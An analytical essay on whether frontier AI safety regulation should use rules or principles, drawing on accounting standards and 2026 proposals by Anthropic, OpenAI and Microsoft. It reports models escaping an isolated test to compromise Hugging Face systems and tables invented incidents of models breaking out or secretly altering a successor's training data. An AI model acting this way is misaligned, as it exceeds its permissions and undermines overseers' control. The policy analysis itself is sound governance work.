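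AI safety practice is much younger than accounting. When the accounting boards argued about leases, accountants had known the faults of the competing methods for decades. The safety frameworks of Anthropic and OpenAI date only from 2023. A detailed rule on how to test a model would lock in methods that may turn out to be bad, which is a reason to prefer principles.

Frontier AI standards would also apply to far fewer companies than accounting standards do. IFRS applies to thousands of listed companies, while the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, counts roughly five frontier laboratories. A rule that applies to five companies may never be worth the effort of writing it, and a regulator can examine each company separately. However, five companies can easily agree to read a vague word leniently.

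The speed of change in frontier AI also favours principles, or at least rules that can be revised within months, because a list of dangerous capabilities might be out of date in a year.

Secrecy in AI development favours rules over principles. Inspectors can walk round an aircraft or an enrichment plant, but developers train models in data centres that outsiders can barely see into, as SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) points out. An outsider can check whether a report arrived on time without learning any secrets, but to check whether a developer judged a risk sensibly, they have to see the evidence that the developer most wants to protect.

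Military rivalry also favours rules, though only a few. The accounting boards questioned each other's judgement but had no reason to fear each other's companies. A government that suspects a rival of cheating gains little from the rival's promise to take appropriate care, and would want rules it could catch the rival breaking. It would also want to exempt its own armed forces.

The last difference is that some harm from AI may be irreversible and fall on people who never dealt with the developer. Courts can settle what an accounting principle means after the event because a company can restate its accounts and its investors can sue. A pandemic cannot be undone, so somebody has to decide what a safety requirement means before the developer acts, which Kaplow regarded as the mark of a rule. But officials can also settle the question in advance by applying a principle to each model before its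 release, which keeps the principle's flexibility. This is feasible for five companies, though it would be far too expensive for thousands.

### Principles first, with close oversight

Schuett and colleagues recommended in 2024 that lawmakers start with broad principles, such as requiring developers to reduce risks "to an acceptable level", and make the requirements more rule-like as good practice emerges. Their recommendation depends on regulators and independent outsiders closely overseeing how developers meet the principles, and on governments urgently building the expertise for that oversight.

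Close oversight would give regulators powers to investigate and correct a developer's practices, and some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices. Before releasing a new system, a developer might have to submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough.

Schuett and colleagues judge how specific a requirement can be by asking how well experts understand the risk, whether anyone knows what conduct would reduce it, how much companies need legal certainty, and whether companies' interests match the public's. To choose who should write the details, they consider who has the knowledge, who can update the text quickly, whose interests are closest to its aim, and whether anyone can oversee the writer.

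They thought governments could already be quite specific about what developers must report, because it is clear which kinds of information are useful, and companies have reasons to withhold them. They wanted security requirements to be moderately specific, and requirements for testing, safeguards against misuse and policies on dangerous capabilities to be worded abstractly for the time being, even in voluntary standards.

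American nuclear regulation moved in the opposite direction. It began with detailed rules, which did not prevent the 1979 Three Mile Island accident and were still considered too burdensome. In the 1990s the regulator moved towards principles. But nuclear regulators started with more expertise than the industry, because the US military had developed the technology, while AI regulators started with less expertise than AI companies.

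### Checking seven assumptions against 2026

Schuett and colleagues based their advice on seven assumptions and accepted that a more rule-based approach might be better if any of them proved false. Events in 2026 support some of the assumptions more than others.

- Experts understand the risks poorly, and the risks change quickly. This is still broadly true. The Institute for Security and Technology found in June that nobody had agreed methods for measuring loss of control, or AI that improves itself. But drafters have now seen some failures happen. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how its models escaped an isolated cybersecurity test and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to target it.
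- Many safety practices are new. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before any frontier training run of a certain kind continues, but described full safety cases as something to build towards. Microsoft wrote in February that it expected to revise its own safety framework significantly. A few practices, such as isolating test environments and keeping logs, are probably settled enough for rules.
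- Developers are the best placed to improve safety practices. This is less true of weapons than of training methods. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* concedes that the US government has classified intelligence and expertise in chemical, biological and nuclear defence that no company can match.
- Developers' interests differ from the public's. The evidence for this has grown. OpenAI described its own pause in training as costly to its competitive position, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*. Schuett and colleagues could not tell whether this assumption favours rules or principles, since a self-interested company can exploit either.
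- Regulators have limited expertise and access. Their access has improved. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body, examine unreleased models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to allow government safety checks* (2026). Anthropic already submits its models to CAISI and the British institute. Newsday reported that an executive order lets the government vet the most advanced systems for up to 30 days before release. But the process is voluntary, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Fortune (2026) in July that the government "doesn't have the tools it needs".
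- Regulators can assess a company's practices more easily than they can write detailed rules. American officials tried something like this in June, when they ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its best models. They had learned that users could get around the safeguards of a model released only days earlier, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026). They acted fast without a detailed rule, but they eased the order within weeks, so it is weak evidence that they judged well.
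- Developers can handle legal uncertainty. They can certainly afford lawyers. But Smith complained of "regulation without transparent or complete rules" and said that businesses cannot plan without rules, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft's Brad Smith* (2026). His target was a series of orders that companies could not foresee. A published principle with a right of appeal would leave them much less uncertain.

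Schuett and colleagues expected rules to follow as practice matured, but faster progress in AI makes that sequence difficult. According to *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), AI agents can now do some tasks that would take skilled researchers several days, and the recent jump in capabilities led OpenAI to endorse California bills it had previously declined to support. If new dangers keep arriving, practice may never mature for the newest ones. Lawmakers who waited for the whole field to settle would also delay rules on matters that are ready now, such as which incidents to report.

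### Mandatory testing, industry standards or a common minimum

The main proposals of 2026 differ over who should decide whether a model is safe. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) calls for a law requiring governments to test the most advanced models before release. Microsoft argues that these models may have abilities nobody has seen before, and that the government's expertise and sensitive data are most useful for such models. It also wants legislators to give officials graduated powers in advance. These would start with demands for more information and could end with limits on access to computing power.

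Anthropic (2026) sets out a more detailed version in its Advanced AI Framework, published in June. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would test for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. At least one independent evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, examine the most capable models, and publish any disagreement with the developer.

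Anthropic leaves open how to block a dangerous model. Under one option, an agency could fine a developer or prohibit further releases, but only for listed failings. These include a missing report, an unqualified evaluator, too little time or access for the evaluator, and a finding that the model poses a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could not act on its own view of the risk. That protects developers from arbitrary orders like the one in June, but it leaves the decisive judgement with the developer and an evaluator the developer may have chosen. Anthropic suggests that government could rate evaluators and assign them at random.

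Testers' capacity is the weak point of any compulsory test. The Institute for Security and Technology raised this problem about OpenAI's June blueprint. Under the blueprint, CAISI would have to evaluate models before release but could not block them, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluators missed their deadline. Suppose developers release 30 models a year and each test occupies one team for a month. An agency with two teams could test 24, so six would be released untested. If the law made developers wait instead, it would delay six models for reasons unrelated to their safety. Either way, passing the law before hiring the testers would achieve little.

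OpenAI also wants compulsory national requirements, but puts more emphasis on what companies can start immediately. Lehane wrote in September that OpenAI would work with other laboratories on industry-led standards "with or without government support", beginning with monitoring for models that act against their developers' intentions. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published twelve days later, proposes complementary national and international standards, common measurements and shared protocols for reporting incidents, with the United States in the lead. According to AFP, the standards authority that the three companies are planning grew out of a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind.

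The best argument for industry-led standards is that companies can change how they monitor internal models next month, while a law might take years. If all the leading developers follow the same standard, a cautious developer also loses less ground to its rivals. Lehane presents such standards as an addition to federal law. But if Congress never acts, there will be only the voluntary standards, and no official will have the power over them that the SEC has over the FASB. Analysts at the Brookings Institution argued in July that the G7 should accept the companies' help in writing standards only if the resulting agreement is enforceable, as SiliconANGLE reported.

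Sustainability reporting offers a third model, a common minimum that each country can add to. The IFRS Foundation created the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB) in 2021 to write standards on what companies tell investors about matters such as climate risk. The board issued its first two standards in June 2023 and calls them a global baseline. Investors can compare the core disclosures of companies in every country that adopts them, and ignore any extra disclosures a national regulator requires. The European Union's own standards, for instance, also require companies to report how they affect people and the environment.

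The arrangement does not stop countries from leaving things out. Australia made its version of the ISSB's climate standard compulsory for large companies in stages from 2025, but left the general standard voluntary. The baseline also started with disclosure, where countries' additions rarely conflict because a company can simply disclose more, whereas requirements about conduct can conflict. If a country had required its own officials to test Anthropic's models in June, the American order against foreign access might have made it illegal for Anthropic to comply.

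Microsoft proposes something close to a baseline for checks on customers. Anyone buying very large amounts of computing power or access to dangerous capabilities would face checks similar to those banks have long used to verify who their customers are. Governments would agree on minimum checks and on what triggers a closer look, and would accept each other's test results where the methods were equivalent. Anthropic would allow local additions in the United States, because it opposes any federal law that displaces state laws without matching the strongest protections.

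A common minimum fits the evidence from accounting better than a single complete standard, because countries will change a complete standard anyway. A minimum also doesn't require every country to employ people who can test a frontier model. The few that do, such as the United States and Britain, could add compulsory testing, and other countries could rely on their results. The minimum could become the most that any developer does, so governments would have to raise it regularly.

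### What each requirement needs

The table applies this to six kinds of requirement. The form given for each is a judgement based on accounting's experience and the limited evidence on AI, and the carve-outs and local interpretations are predictions.

| Requirement | Form the evidence favours | Likely carve-out or local reading | Enforcement needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions and test protocols | Rules for definitions, scoring and what testers must disclose; a principle for how hard they must try | Countries accept only their own institute's tests | Qualified testers, and joint exercises to compare them |
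| Incident reports | A rule listing events and deadlines, with a general clause for the unforeseen | Models in internal or military use left out | Access to logs, protection for whistleblowers, heavy penalties for concealment |
| Security of model weights | A principle scaled to the likely thief, with a few compulsory controls | Developers plan for criminals and not for foreign states | Confidential attacks on the developer's defences by security specialists |
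| Misuse safeguards | A required result, tested with attacks that change | Countries disagree about what counts as misuse; government customers get exemptions | Repeated, unannounced testing after release |
| Judgements of acceptable risk | A principle, with a written argument that somebody reviews before release | "Acceptable" follows what competitors accept | A regulator able to reject the argument and delay the release |
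| Conditions for halting development | A rule for what triggers a pause and who can end it; a principle for what counts as safe enough | States exempt laboratories they see as vital in a race | Outside knowledge of large training runs, and mutual checks between rival states |

Definitions need to be rules because every other requirement depends on them. The two meanings of "probable" in accounting can lead to opposite answers from the same facts, and so can the scoring choices in the joint tests of AI agents. But Schuett and colleagues were right that nobody should prescribe how to draw out a model's abilities, because the best method differs between models and the developer's staff usually know it best. A protocol can therefore specify how to count a refusal and let the tester choose the prompts.

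Public rules on security have an unusual drawback, since a complete list of required defences would also help thieves. Anthropic's wording is a principle: a security programme must withstand outsiders and insiders and be "scaled to the consequences of compromise". A developer could interpret this weakly by assuming that only ordinary criminals will attack. Compulsory penetration tests, in which hired specialists try to break in, would expose that assumption. Anthropic would require developers to report the kinds of weakness found and their progress in fixing them. National security agencies know more than most companies about attacks by foreign states, so they could write some of the controls and keep the details secret.

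For misuse safeguards, Schuett and colleagues suggest that standards specify a result, such as a given level of resistance to jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions. A numerical target would let people compare developers, but developers would be tempted to train their models on a fixed set of test questions, much as airlines designed leases around the 90% test. Testers would therefore have to keep some attacks secret and replace them often. Standards can set more detailed rules for checking customers because banks have developed that practice over many years.

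Nobody can yet write a rule for acceptable risk because there is no agreed unit for measuring it. The experiments on leases suggest that a principle restrains people who expect to have to defend their decisions, so the developer should have to argue its case in writing to someone who can reject it. Under a useful test from Anthropic, readers of the public version of that document should reach much the same conclusion about the level of risk as they would with all the developer's information. An independent evaluator who has seen both the public and full versions can judge whether they would.

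Halting is different because the developer would be deciding whether to stop when it has the most to lose by stopping. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. At each agreed limit, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before continuing. Microsoft proposes limits that tighten as AI systems do more of the research into their successors without human direction.

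A developer that pauses alone falls behind its rivals, so each needs to know that the others will pause at the same point. A standard of "unacceptable risk" doesn't specify that point. But a fixed threshold for how well a model predicts text, one of the measures OpenAI has proposed, would tempt developers to stop training just short of it or to choose test text that keeps the model's score below it. A rule that requires a pause when a model reaches the threshold on any one of several measures would be harder to evade. Reaching a threshold should start a review rather than impose a permanent ban, because the threshold will sometimes be wrong. The agreement must also specify who can end the pause, because a developer with that power could resume whenever it wished.

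### Incident reporting in both forms

As a principle, the requirement could be a single sentence:

> A developer must promptly inform its regulator of any serious safety incident.

As a rule, it needs a list:

> A developer must report each of the following within 72 hours of learning of it: (a) someone copies a model's weights without permission; (b) a model enters a computer system that its developer had not allowed it to enter; (c) a model contributes to a death or serious injury.

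The two versions give different results for five invented events.

| Event | Under the principle | Under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copies the weights, and nobody has been hurt | Report, perhaps after weeks of investigation | Report within 72 hours |
| A model breaks out of a test and reads another company's files | Some developers report it, and others treat it as a test result | Report within 72 hours |
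| A model tries to break out, and the last safeguard stops it | Few developers report it | No report |
| A model secretly alters its successor's training data, using access that the developer gave it | Report, if the developer thinks it serious | No report |
| A model logs in to an unused office computer by mistake | No report | Report within 72 hours |

The rule works better for the theft and the break-out because it removes the developer's excuses for delay. It does not cover the altered training data, arguably the most worrying of the five events, because nobody thought to list it. It also requires trivial reports. If ten developers each had two harmless logins a week, the regulator would receive 1,040 extra reports a year and might overlook a serious one.

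Companies' proposals differ on which incidents to list. Anthropic's June definition covers any theft of weights, even if nobody is hurt, which is broader than the laws of California and Illinois. But it covers a loss of control only if that causes death or injury, so the break-out in the table would probably go unreported, although it resembles the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's proposal covers such a break-out. Lehane wants developers to give prompt written notice to an affected organisation when a model gets past its security without authorisation and "materially" accesses, alters or destroys protected systems or confidential information. The word "materially" would exclude most harmless logins, but applying it requires some of the judgement that the list was meant to remove.

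Regulators could take a long time to agree on a list. Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure in 2022, but four years later the United States still had no settled definition of a reportable incident, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. Governments would do better to agree on a short list soon than to wait until 2030 for a complete one.

A combined version would keep the three listed events and the 72-hour deadline, but limit the second event to systems that belong to somebody else or hold sensitive material. It would also require developers to report, within 15 days, any other event that creates a comparable danger. This general clause would get the altered training data reported, at least by a developer that expected a regulator to question its silence. Microsoft suggests a separate channel for near misses, such as the failed break-out,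 where companies can share warnings with legal protection. A developer that risked a fine for every near miss would have a reason to stop looking for them.

The most likely exemption is for models that a developer has not released. It would remove much of the requirement's value, since a model is often still in testing when it breaks out or tampers with training data. Governments will almost certainly exempt military models as well. Countries will probably differ on when the 72 hours begin and which dangers are "comparable". A joint group, like the one the accounting boards set up on revenue, could publish answers to both questions.

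A regulator can easily punish a late report, because the developer's logs show when staff knew. Concealment is harder to detect. Under OpenAI's proposal, the organisation whose systems the model entered would also know about the incident and could tell the regulator. Outsiders may not know about a theft of weights, so the regulator would depend on employees willing to report it.

The penalty for concealment also has to outweigh the benefit. Suppose that admitting a theft would cost a developer $200 million in lost contracts, and that a concealed theft has a 40% chance of being discovered. A company that cared only about money would report the theft only if the fine for concealment were more than $500 million. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover exceeds that amount for developers with turnover above about $17 billion. California's maximum penalty for a violation is far too low, so its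 officials would have to rely on the developer's fear for its reputation, but in this case that fear is also the developer's reason to hide the theft.
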